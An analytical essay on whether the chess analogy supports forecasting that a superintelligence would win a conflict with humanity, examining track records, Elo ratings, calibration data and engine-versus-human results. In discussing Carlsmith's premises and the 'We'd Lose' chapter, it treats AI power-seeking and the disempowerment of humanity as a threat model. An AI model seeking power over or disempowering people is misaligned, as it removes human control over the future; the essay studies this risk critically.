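# How we know an opponent is stronger: chess track records and untested AI

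## What does the chess comparison claim, and why does a track record matter to it?

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence expect that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would defeat humanity if the two came into conflict. Nobody can say in detail how it would win, which seems like a good reason to doubt the forecast. The usual reply is a comparison with chess. A person playing a modern engine (a program that plays chess or another board game) can't predict its moves but knows it will win. People who make the comparison think the outcome of a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity over control of the future (the "decisive contest") would be predictable in the same way.

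Chess engines, though, have played an enormous number of games, and anyone can look up the results. This gives them a track record, which is the set of results an agent has already obtained in the kind of contest someone wants to forecast. No superintelligence exists yet, so none has a track record in the decisive contest or in anything else. People are rightly confident about chess, but it is not obvious how much of that confidence would be justified without a track record.

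### Kasparov, the airport and Stockfish

The argument goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not close to contending for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men apart by their play. His only way to guess either man's next move is to look for the best move himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his guess about any move, so it is unclear what that belief means.

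He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects it to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions and the less on draws and wins for Mr. G. A vast number of possible games fit this belief, but it is still a prediction, because a draw would count against it.

The essay's second example is a car ride, with no opponent. A friend in a distant city offers to drive Yudkowsky to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, and he does not need to know where in the city they started. He is still confident enough of reaching the airport to rely on the ride to catch his flight.

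Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison again on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they replace Kasparov with Stockfish 17, a version of one of the world's strongest chess engines. Chess ratings are estimated from past results, and TechSpot puts modern Stockfish's at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest human player. The chess case therefore supports very confident predictions. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal cites an estimated chance of 1 in 1.3 million of winning a game against Stockfish, and suspects that the real chance is even lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

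Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to AIs that act in the real world. They write that the smarter such a system is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online essay, argues that an AI might win a fight for control of the future without being superior in every field, just as Stockfish beats every human without understanding every position better than every human does.

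### Why the result can be predictable when the moves are not

The first half of the claim, that the moves are unpredictable, follows from a short argument. A player who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its moves. Writers on AI call this Vinge's Principle, after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a character much smarter than himself. Yampolskiy (2019) claims a formal proof of the general version, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

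The second half of the claim is stranger, because someone who cannot predict the steps of a process usually cannot predict where it ends either. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, contains a thought experiment that shows what is different about chess. On every turn of a game against Deep Blue, a human player writes down a probability for each of the machine's legal moves. If there are 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks each of its moves at random according to the player's probabilities.

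On each turn, the player has the same expectations about which move either opponent will make, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the player thought very unlikely, the player should conclude that the move is good for a reason they missed, and become less hopeful of winning. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one drawn at random, so the player should become more hopeful.

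The forecasts of the moves are the same in both cases, so the forecast of the result must come from a separate belief that Deep Blue chooses moves for their tendency to win and is good at choosing them. People need this belief because they cannot trace every line of play to its end, as a being with unlimited computing power could.

One reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C gives a predictable room temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The actions vary so that the result can stay the same. Similarly, on the airport drive, the friend takes another street if one is closed, so the passenger's forecast does not change. A forecaster can ignore the steps only if they know, rather than just hope, that this sort of correction is happening.

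### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky says he needs to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough to drive through it. The last two beliefs are both about ability, so the forecast has two premises: the agent has a particular goal, and it is able to achieve it.

The first premise needs almost no argument in chess, where the rules define winning, but it is much harder to establish for an AI in the wider world. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the destination a free parameter, since two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite things. Some critics attack the comparison at this point. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an online essay, argues that training a program to win within the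 rules of chess gives it no tendency to "try to win" anything outside them. That may well be right, but it is a different objection from the one about track records, since a person could accept all of it and still expect to lose to Stockfish every time.

On the second premise, Yudkowsky remarks in passing that knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the city, a property of both. The same is true of ability in general. An excellent driver may do badly in a city with no signs and no map. The Arbital article also acknowledges that the pattern breaks down in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child will draw against any opponent, however intelligent. To predict that a smarter agent will win, a forecaster therefore needs to know that the contest leaves room for better play and that the agent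 is skilled at that contest.

### The objection from track records

Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov is better than Mr. G because Kasparov spent years beating other grandmasters and the results were public. By his own account, Yudkowsky could not have learned this from watching them play, since he cannot distinguish their levels of skill. He also has no theory of how Kasparov's mind finds its moves. The commenter with the thermostat, whom other readers address as Richard, pointed to Kasparov's record at the time: "His track record demonstrates that he can defeat all ordinary masters of the game."

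Richard wanted to show that predicting Kasparov's victory involved no mystery, not to raise a doubt about AI. He compared two ways of knowing that a system can reach its goal. People know that a thermostat can because they understand its mechanism. They understand almost nothing about the mechanism behind Kasparov's play, so they rely on his track record instead.

The airport example also relies on a track record, though an unstated one. Yudkowsky writes that he "must credit" his friend with the ability to plan the route, but does not say why. Presumably it is because the friend lives there and drives, and people who set out by car for their local airport nearly always arrive. Stockfish's rating is also a track record, summarized as a number.

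The second premise lacks this support when the opponent is a superintelligence, because there are no results of superintelligences against humanity and no one has a superintelligence whose mechanism they could inspect. The chess comparison does show that a forecaster can be sure of an outcome without knowing any of the steps. This answers the objection that nobody can be confident of losing to an AI without describing how it would win. But the comparison takes the AI's ability as a premise, so it gives the forecaster no further reason to be confident in that ability.

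Defining a "superintelligence" as an AI that is better than humanity at steering the real world leaves open whether any actual system would fit the definition. A defender might use this definition to argue that a track record is beside the point, since the AI's victory more or less follows from it. The sentence on the book's site, "The smarter they are, the easier to predict", implies that our confidence should rise as an AI improves, but it gives no way to tell how capable a particular AI is or how large an advantage it would need to win the decisive contest.

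The objection does not imply that humans would win, or that a superintelligence is impossible or a long way off. Humanity has no record in the decisive contest either, and a missing record is no more evidence of weakness than of strength, since every engine that now beats grandmasters once had not played a game.

A track record also need not consist of exact repetitions of the event in question. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an offer to bet the writer's life savings on AlphaZero, an engine from the AI company DeepMind, against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. The bet is reasonable even though nobody has ever staged that match, because AlphaZero had already decisively beaten the chess engine Stockfish, and the match would change only the number of humans and their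 thinking time. A decisive contest between humans and a superintelligent AI has no agreed rules or starting position, and nobody has played anything much like it. A forecaster may have other, perhaps strong, grounds for expecting the AI to win, but those grounds have to support the forecast without the chess record, and a figure like 1 in 1.3 million cannot simply be transferred from chess.

### Three questions that often run together

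Arguments about AI risk usually combine three questions: whether anyone will build a superintelligence, whether it would oppose humanity, and whether it would win. The third question assumes that the answer to the first two is yes.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives the clearest breakdown of the case for expecting catastrophe by 2070. It divides the case into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first two are that building AI systems with certain powerful abilities will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third and fourth are that such systems will be much harder to build safely than unsafely, and that some of them will seek power over humans in unintended and very damaging ways. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or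 less all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The track-record objection applies only to the fifth premise.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems less capable than a superintelligence, which need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. His fifth premise is also less specific than a prediction about a chess match, since it concerns the combined effect of power-seeking by possibly many systems. But it has the same role in his argument as "Stockfish will win" has in the comparison. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists disempowerment as a separate claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares give it its own chapter, which their book's online resources list as "We'd Lose".

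Two people can agree on the overall risk from AI while disagreeing completely about the chess comparison. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. It is the product of six conditional probabilities, the fifth of which is the chance that the AI would win. The fifth must be at least as large as the product, but we can infer very little else about it from the total. A total of 5% is compatible with near certainty that the AI would win, if the other five probabilities multiply to about 5%. It is also compatible with a 10% chance that the AI would win, if the other five multiply to 50%.

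The confusion can also run the other way. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, recalls that people in early discussions of rogue AI openly treated such a system as hypothetical and asked what would happen if it existed. He thinks many participants drifted away from that framing after the release of ChatGPT. Rapid progress since then is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligence, but it is evidence about who would win the decisive contest only if the abilities that have improved are the ones that would decide it.

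## How does a record of results become a probability of winning?

titotal's estimate that an amateur would beat Stockfish about once in 1.3 million games does not come from counting games. It comes from a formula that turns a difference between two chess ratings into a score. Before judging that formula, it helps to look at a simpler case, in which one side has played many games and won them all.

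Suppose an engine has won all n of its games against club players. The chance that it wins the next one is high but not 100%. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate it. His method starts by treating every win probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each win then makes the high values more plausible and the low ones less so. After n wins, the average of the values, weighted by plausibility, is (n+1)/(n+2). This equals the win rate after adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record.

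A more cautious forecaster will ask how low the true probability could be. If the engine wins each game with probability p, it wins n in a row with probability p^n. Setting p^n to 5% and solving for p gives 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call a 95% lower bound. If the true probability were any lower, the engine would win all n games less than 5% of the time.

| Games, all won | Laplace's estimate | 95% lower bound |
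|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 92% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that still fits a perfect record is about 3 divided by the number of games. Supporting a win probability of at least 99% therefore takes 299 straight wins, and supporting at least 99.9% takes about 3,000. With no games, Laplace's rule gives 50% for any opponent, which is only his starting assumption, and the lower bound on the win probability is zero.

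Both calculations assume that the engine's ability and the playing conditions stay constant. A program that changes with every update doesn't really have a single record, and wins in five-minute games are weaker evidence about games that last for hours. The next opponent must also come from the same population as the earlier ones. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story by Yudkowsky about a small-town chess club, a visiting International Master beats every member he plays. Those wins are good evidence that he would beat the next club member, but almost no evidence that he would beat the world champion. Finally, the games must be independent. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it repeatedly, as people have done against Go programs, and 299 wins over opponents who had not found the flaw then mean much less than the table suggests.

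### Forecasting a game between strangers

Most pairs of chess players never meet, so there are no results between them to count. Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong chess player, designed a rating system that produces a forecast anyway. Each player has a number, the Elo rating, and player A's expected score against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

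Ra and Rb are the ratings of players A and B. E is A's expected score, the average points per game when a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and 200 gives 0.76. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any forecast. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out, this also means that ratings would not change if every player improved by the same amount.

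After a game, a player's new rating is R + K(S − E), where R is the old rating, S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets how far one game can move the rating. With K at 10, a 2500-rated player facing a 2300-rated player gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 2.6 for a draw or 7.6 for a loss. Players whose ratings are too low tend to score more than expected, so their ratings rise until their actual and expected scores match. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a large K makes the rating jump after a few lucky results, while a small K makes it lag behind real changes in ability. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400.

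The formula can predict the result between two players who have never met if they share an opponent. If Ana scores 76% against Ben, and Ben scores 76% against Chloe, then Ana scores about 3.16 points for every point Ben scores against her, and Ben has the same ratio against Chloe. The formula multiplies these ratios and predicts that Ana would score 10 points for every one of Chloe's, or 91%. Longer chains of opponents work the same way, and a rating pool is a set of players connected by such chains.

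If no games connect two groups of players, the difference between their ratings is meaningless, because adding 500 points to everyone in one group would not contradict any result. If only a few games connect them, the difference is unreliable. This is a problem when comparing engines with humans, because engines mostly play one another. A superintelligence that has never played anyone has no results from which to calculate a rating.

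The formula can also convert a claimed chance into a rating. In Yudkowsky's story, a club player called Mr. Humman puts his chances against the visiting master at 40%. An expected score of 40% against a 2400-rated opponent implies a rating of about 2330. That rating also predicts how Humman would do against everyone else in the pool, and his results at the club already contradict it, so his claim can be rejected before he plays the master.

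The weaker player's expected score falls quickly as the rating gap grows. If the same master plays someone rated 1582, the gap is 818 points and the weaker player's expected score is about 0.9%. To check this directly, the master would have to win about 330 games in a row, which is tedious but possible.

titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, is roughly 1,750 points below Magnus Carlsen, who is rated 2853. The formula gives the amateur a 1 in 24,000 chance of winning. By the rule of thumb above, checking this directly would take some 72,000 games without an upset. At a game a day, that would take 197 years, so the assumption that both players' abilities stay constant would fail long before the end.

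### Expected score and the chance of winning

titotal, like many people, reads the 1 in 24,000 as a chance of victory. In fact it is an expected score, which equals the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. An amateur who drew one game in 12,000 and never won would have the same expected score as one who won one game in 24,000 and never drew. The formula puts an upper limit on the chance of a win, but the true chance could be far lower.

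A player's chance of winning can be substantially lower than their expected score, even in ordinary games. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted separate curves for wins, draws and losses to 7.67 million tournament games. His program gives an 1800-rated player with the white pieces a 70% chance of beating a 1600-rated one and a 17% chance of a draw, for an expected score of 78%. Stronger players draw more often, so when a 2400 plays a 2200, the chance of a win drops to 61% and the chance of a draw rises to 31%, though the expected score is nearly the same at 77%.

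The way Elo's system handles draws has caused serious trouble in correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), which describes a replacement for the old system, traces stagnant ratings and poor separation among elite players to this handling of draws.

 

Draws also limit how high ratings can go. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, imagines a player who makes a less than perfect move once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she would at least draw the half of her games in which she made no mistakes. She would therefore score at least 25% of the points, which puts her at most 200 rating points below her opponent. Felten cites an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play. Modern Stockfish is rated 3653, so either the estimate was too low or the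 two numbers are on different scales.

### How the formula compares with real results

Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for many years, has made the most extensive checks. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared the formula with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. The results followed the predicted S-shaped curve, but favourites scored slightly less than expected. Players with a 240-point lead, for example, scored 76% instead of 80%. Treating every rating gap as five-sixths of its official size made the curve match the results.

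The gap between predicted and actual scores later grew. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) found that favourites with a 200-point lead were scoring only 68%, when the formula predicts 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents near 1400, more than double the expected 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as the differences in rating.

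Sonas thinks this happened because the ratings had drifted too far apart, not because the curve is wrong. In his view, the drift came mainly from new players who entered the pool with ratings below their real strength. They took points from established players, who then took points from others, and so the error spread. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000, moving a 1000-rated player up to 1400. It also began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results, which works much like the imaginary win and loss in Laplace's rule. In Sonas's simulations, the full set of changes removed about two-thirds of the discrepancy.

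Favourites' scores also depend on the time control. Elo's formula gives a player with a 500-point lead an expected score of 95%, but favourites with that lead scored about 85% in standard games, 83% in rapid and 82% in blitz. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that on the chess site Lichess the relation between rating gap and score also varies with the time control and the players' level, so it fitted its own curve to the data instead of using Elo's.

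Few games are played across very large rating gaps. In the 2011 data, players who were 700 to 900 points ahead scored between 98% and 100%, about what the formula predicts, but only 53 of those games had a gap of exactly 700. Sonas saw some sign that scores might level off at around 99% once the gap passed 800 points. If they do, because even great players fall ill or blunder, the amateur's chance is far better than 1 in 24,000. titotal makes a similar point, joking that the real odds would depend on whether Carlsen was drunk.

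A more recent count suggests that upsets are not very rare. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas's figures for 199 games between grandmasters rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The grandmasters scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The seven points they dropped could be anything from seven losses to fourteen draws. Some of their opponents were probably improving juniors whose ratings had not caught up with their strength, but a forecaster who has only the ratings can't tell which ones.

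### When results run in a circle

Multiplying ratios along a chain of opponents works only if results are transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A is likely to beat C. Rock, paper, scissors is not transitive. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get equal ratings, and the formula gives 50% for every pairing when the true figure is always 0% or 100%.

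*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo's formula holds if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. It also shows that ratings settle where each player's total predicted score equals their total actual score. These totals can match perfectly even when the forecasts for individual pairings are wrong.

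Circular results have occurred among real Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding extra numbers for each program to represent circular results gave the right favourite in all three.

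Ratings can mislead even without a circle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player examples. Suppose Ana beats Ben and Chloe 55% of the time each, while Ben beats Chloe 95% of the time. Ana is the favourite against both. But if all three play each other equally often, Ben collects the most points because he beats Chloe so often, and so he gets the highest rating. The formula then wrongly makes him the favourite against Ana.

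Elo's formula requires much more than a consistent ranking. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) distinguishes several strengths of transitivity. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, weak transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time, while strong transitivity requires at least 76%. Elo's formula requires exactly 91%.

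Chess results seem fairly close to transitive. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and found a fully transitive pattern among pairs who had met more than 80 times. The video game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. But the chess result covers only strong players who met often. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) warn that researchers rarely check the assumption of transitivity and that violations are common. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo ratings predict results well even though real game data break the model's assumptions.

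### How much of "1 in 24,000" is measurement?

Nobody has observed a long series of games between players 1,750 points apart, and FIDE's list no longer contains a gap that large because its minimum rating was raised to 1400. titotal estimated the amateur's rating of 1100 using an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings to FIDE's scale. The amateur's chance of winning has to be extrapolated, and the result depends heavily on the method.

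| Method | Expected score of an 1100 against a 2853 |
|---|---|
| Elo's formula as given above | 1 in 24,000 |
| Sonas's five-sixths correction from 2011 | 1 in 4,500 |
| FIDE's 2024 adjustment, which turns 1100 into 1460 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Elo's original bell curve | about 1 in 3 billion |

The last row uses Elo's earlier assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. At a gap of 200 points, the bell curve and the newer formula both give the stronger player 76%, and at 400 points they give 92% and 91%. The two are hard to tell apart using ordinary tournament results, but at 1,750 points their figures for the weaker player differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

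Chess players have measured how often favourites score at rating gaps of up to several hundred points, with fewer results for gaps up to about 900. That is enough to establish that Carlsen would be an overwhelming favourite, and he is one in every row of the table. The shape of the curve beyond the data is a modelling assumption, and so is the claim that the same ratios keep multiplying across another 850 points. The size of the "1 in 24,000" figure comes mostly from those assumptions.

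## What have engines shown against human players?

Strong engines have rarely played serious games against the world's best players. Nearly all the even matches, in which both sides started with a full set of pieces, took place between 1996 and 2006, and the main ones fit in a short table.

| Date | Engine and opponent | Games | Score (engine first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov | 6 | 2–4 |
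| May 1997 | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov | 6 | 3.5–2.5 |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 8 | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, Garry Kasparov | 6 | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz, Garry Kasparov | 4 | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Three engines, three grandmasters | 12 | 8.5–3.5 |
| 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 6 | 5.5–0.5 |
| November 2005 | Three engines, three former FIDE champions | 12 | 8–4 |
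| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 6 | 4–2 |

Kasparov was world champion when he first played Deep Blue. He lost the opening game, then won three of the next five and drew the other two. A year later an updated Deep Blue beat him by a single point. The terms favoured the machine, since IBM's team could study hundreds of his games and modify the program between games, while he had no access to its recent games. He demanded a rematch, but IBM refused and dismantled the computer. Kramnik got better terms for his 2002 match against Deep Fritz. He had several months to practise against a copy of the program, and its programmers froze the code before the match.

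The most famous matches are the two Deep Blue matches, Hydra's match and Kramnik's second match, which account for 24 of the 66 games in the table. Engines scored 61% of the points across all 66 games. Under Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 80 points, far below the 800 that people quote today. But the engines were improving quickly. They scored slightly under half the points up to the end of 2003 and 72% after that.

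Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, and Kramnik, in 2006, won none of their combined 12 games against engines. By the method used earlier for perfect records, that result is still compatible with a 22% chance of a human win in each game. Between those two matches, on 21 November 2005, the former FIDE champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz, the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions.

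Matches on even terms stopped because people thought they knew which side was stronger. After Kramnik's defeat, in which he overlooked a checkmate in one move, the computer scientist Monty Newborn said of further matches, "The science is done." ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article that gives two reasons the matches stopped: the best humans no longer wanted to play engines in public, and the games would not have been interesting, since even Magnus Carlsen would be expected to lose nearly all of them.

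Engines also won later contests against human players. In 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, although it examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports a match at very fast speeds against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network. Tang, a grandmaster, scored 4 points out of 44. However, engines have a greater advantage in very fast games. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, lost his six faster games against the program Rebel 10 by 4.5–1.5 but won the two slow ones 1.5–0.5.

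### From old engines to Stockfish

No leading player has played a recent version of Stockfish in a serious match on even terms. We are confident that Carlsen would lose one, but the evidence is indirect. Older engines beat the best human players, and each generation of engines since has beaten the one before it.

Stockfish's developers test their program in public. Anyone can propose a change to the code. Volunteers' computers then play the changed program against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games, and the maintainers normally accept the change only if it passes. They also test new versions against earlier releases. According to a participant in *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum discussion, these longer tests have used deliberately lopsided openings since Stockfish 16 came out in June 2023, because balanced openings had led to so many draws that testing wasted computer time.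 The same participant asks whether two wins and 998 draws would count as "always" beating an opponent.

Much of Stockfish's recent progress is therefore visible only in positions chosen to reveal it. That would matter a great deal in forecasting a match between two engines, but it matters much less in forecasting a game against a person, where it is enough to know that the new version is no weaker than the old one.

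Independent testers compare engines from different developers. The best-known group, CCRL, based its May 2026 blitz list on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. CCRL normally has each pair play 30 to 60 games and tries to avoid pairing programs more than about 400 points apart. Small rating gaps are much easier to measure than large ones. If two programs are 1,000 points apart, Elo's formula gives the weaker one about one point in 317 games, so a 100-game match would probably show only that it lost. If four other programs divide that gap into steps of 200 points, the weaker program in each pair should score about 24 points out of 100, which testers can check.

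The method fails when there are too few games linking the players. John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, described a 2023 example in a reply to *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess. He had given several versions of Stockfish fixed amounts of search per move. With small amounts, all the versions played one another, but with large amounts, each played only copies of itself that searched more or less deeply. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4000, while those of newer and much stronger versions levelled off at around 3600. Stockfish 10 was also rated above Stockfish 11, but when Kominek later had those two play each other with equal search, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50.

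### Why 3700 is not a FIDE rating

CCRL's lists have the same problem at their lower end, where no regular games link them to human ratings. Kominek describes even the group's blitz and rapid lists as separate rating pools, and the same version of Stockfish has a different rating in each. CCRL (2026) rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz, and the De Billoëz thread gives about 3600 in rapid. *The latest CCRL update (22nd November 2025)* (2025) gives it 4080 on CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Compared with Carlsen's 2853, the rapid rating implies that he would score about one point in 75 games, and the blitz rating about one in 220, but neither rating measures how he would actually do against it.

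Ratings also depend on the choice of openings and the statistical method. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explains in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that balanced openings produce many draws between top engines, which brings their ratings closer together. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and a programmer of the engine Komodo, compared CCRL with CEGT, a rival list, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*. For engines suited to players rated about 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings were about 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT's. He suspected that the truth lay in between, but had very little human data.

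SSDF, a Swedish group that tested chess computers for decades, lowered its ratings repeatedly in the 1980s to bring them into line with human ones. In 2000 it took off another 100 points because the top computers' ratings were still too high. The reductions add up to about 280 points, so the list had drifted a long way even while people still played computers often enough to correct it. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) shows the top engine above 3600, more than two decades after the last adjustment.

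A forecast for an even game requires only that today's engines be at least as good against people as the engines of 2006 were, so the exact gap doesn't matter. The evidence that they are is strong. The rules of the game haven't changed, each new engine has played many games against engines of similar strength, and the improvement since 2006 is so large that today's engines would still rank higher even if the ratings were off by several hundred points. Engines could still have become better at beating one another but worse against people. Recent games between people and engines are strong evidence against this, although the engine started with fewer pieces in nearly all of them.

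### What happens when the engine starts a piece down

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with less material. These games were once a common way to make a mismatch interesting, and engines now play them against humans for the same reason. They also test how well an engine's record in standard games predicts its results at odds, because only the starting position changes.

titotal, the amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, he won about half. Without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before he managed a draw, and he needed some 30 more games to get his first win. Chess players traditionally count a rook as five points and two bishops as six, so the last two handicaps look almost equal on paper. titotal's explanation is that a rook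 does little in the corner where it starts, so Stockfish plays the opening at nearly full strength without it.

Grandmasters found handicaps hard to judge too. ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015) describes an August 2015 match in which Petr Neuman, rated 2464, played Komodo with two extra pawns in five games and one extra pawn in a sixth. Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Neuman won the match. In January 2016, at the same time control, Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, rated 2787, with a different handicap in each. Nakamura drew twice with an extra pawn and once with a rook against a knight. In the last game he made four moves before Komodo's first, and he lost. In notes that ChessBase reprints, Kaufman wrote that some people had expected the free moves to be the easiest handicap for Nakamura and others the hardest.

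In *Nakamura vs. Komodo* (2016), a TalkChess thread, 19 people predicted Komodo's score before the match. Their forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 3 points, and six correctly picked 2.5. The third game could easily have gone the other way, since Kaufman expected Komodo to lose it after Nakamura's strong opening. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played Komodo, starting each game with an extra knight. Most commentators favoured the engine, but Smerdon won 5–1. Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon* recounts that Kaufman and a colleague were soon discussing how to make the next match fairer, for example by giving Komodo two moves at the start or forbidding the human to castle.

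### Leela's odds bots

The largest set of results from odds games comes from versions of Leela Chess Zero adapted to play with missing pieces. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games on Lichess.

Most of those games are weak evidence of how well people would do if they tried their hardest, and the organised matches are more informative. The blog post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs the results of one of the bots, suggests that players who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while losing players carry on. Leela also moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace. The author guesses that the ratings implied by the data are a couple of hundred points too high for Leela.

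| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time control | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 2 wins, 6 losses, 2 draws |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 1 loss, 7 draws |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | Lost the match |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 5 losses, 8 draws |
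| March 2026 | Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 20–14 |

Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings, and both had an extra knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the reversal to a new neural network. Navara had faced an ordinary Leela network adjusted to avoid simple, drawish play, while Liang faced one trained specifically for odds games. Navara's win would have been a poor predictor of Liang's match nine months later.

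An engine needs a different kind of skill when it is a knight down than it does in ordinary chess, where it does well to play as if its opponent will find the best reply. Kaufman noticed in the Nakamura match that this works poorly in a handicap game. Komodo made a draw too easy by playing as though Nakamura could find every move it could. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away more pawns. A specialist network can learn to set problems that people get wrong.

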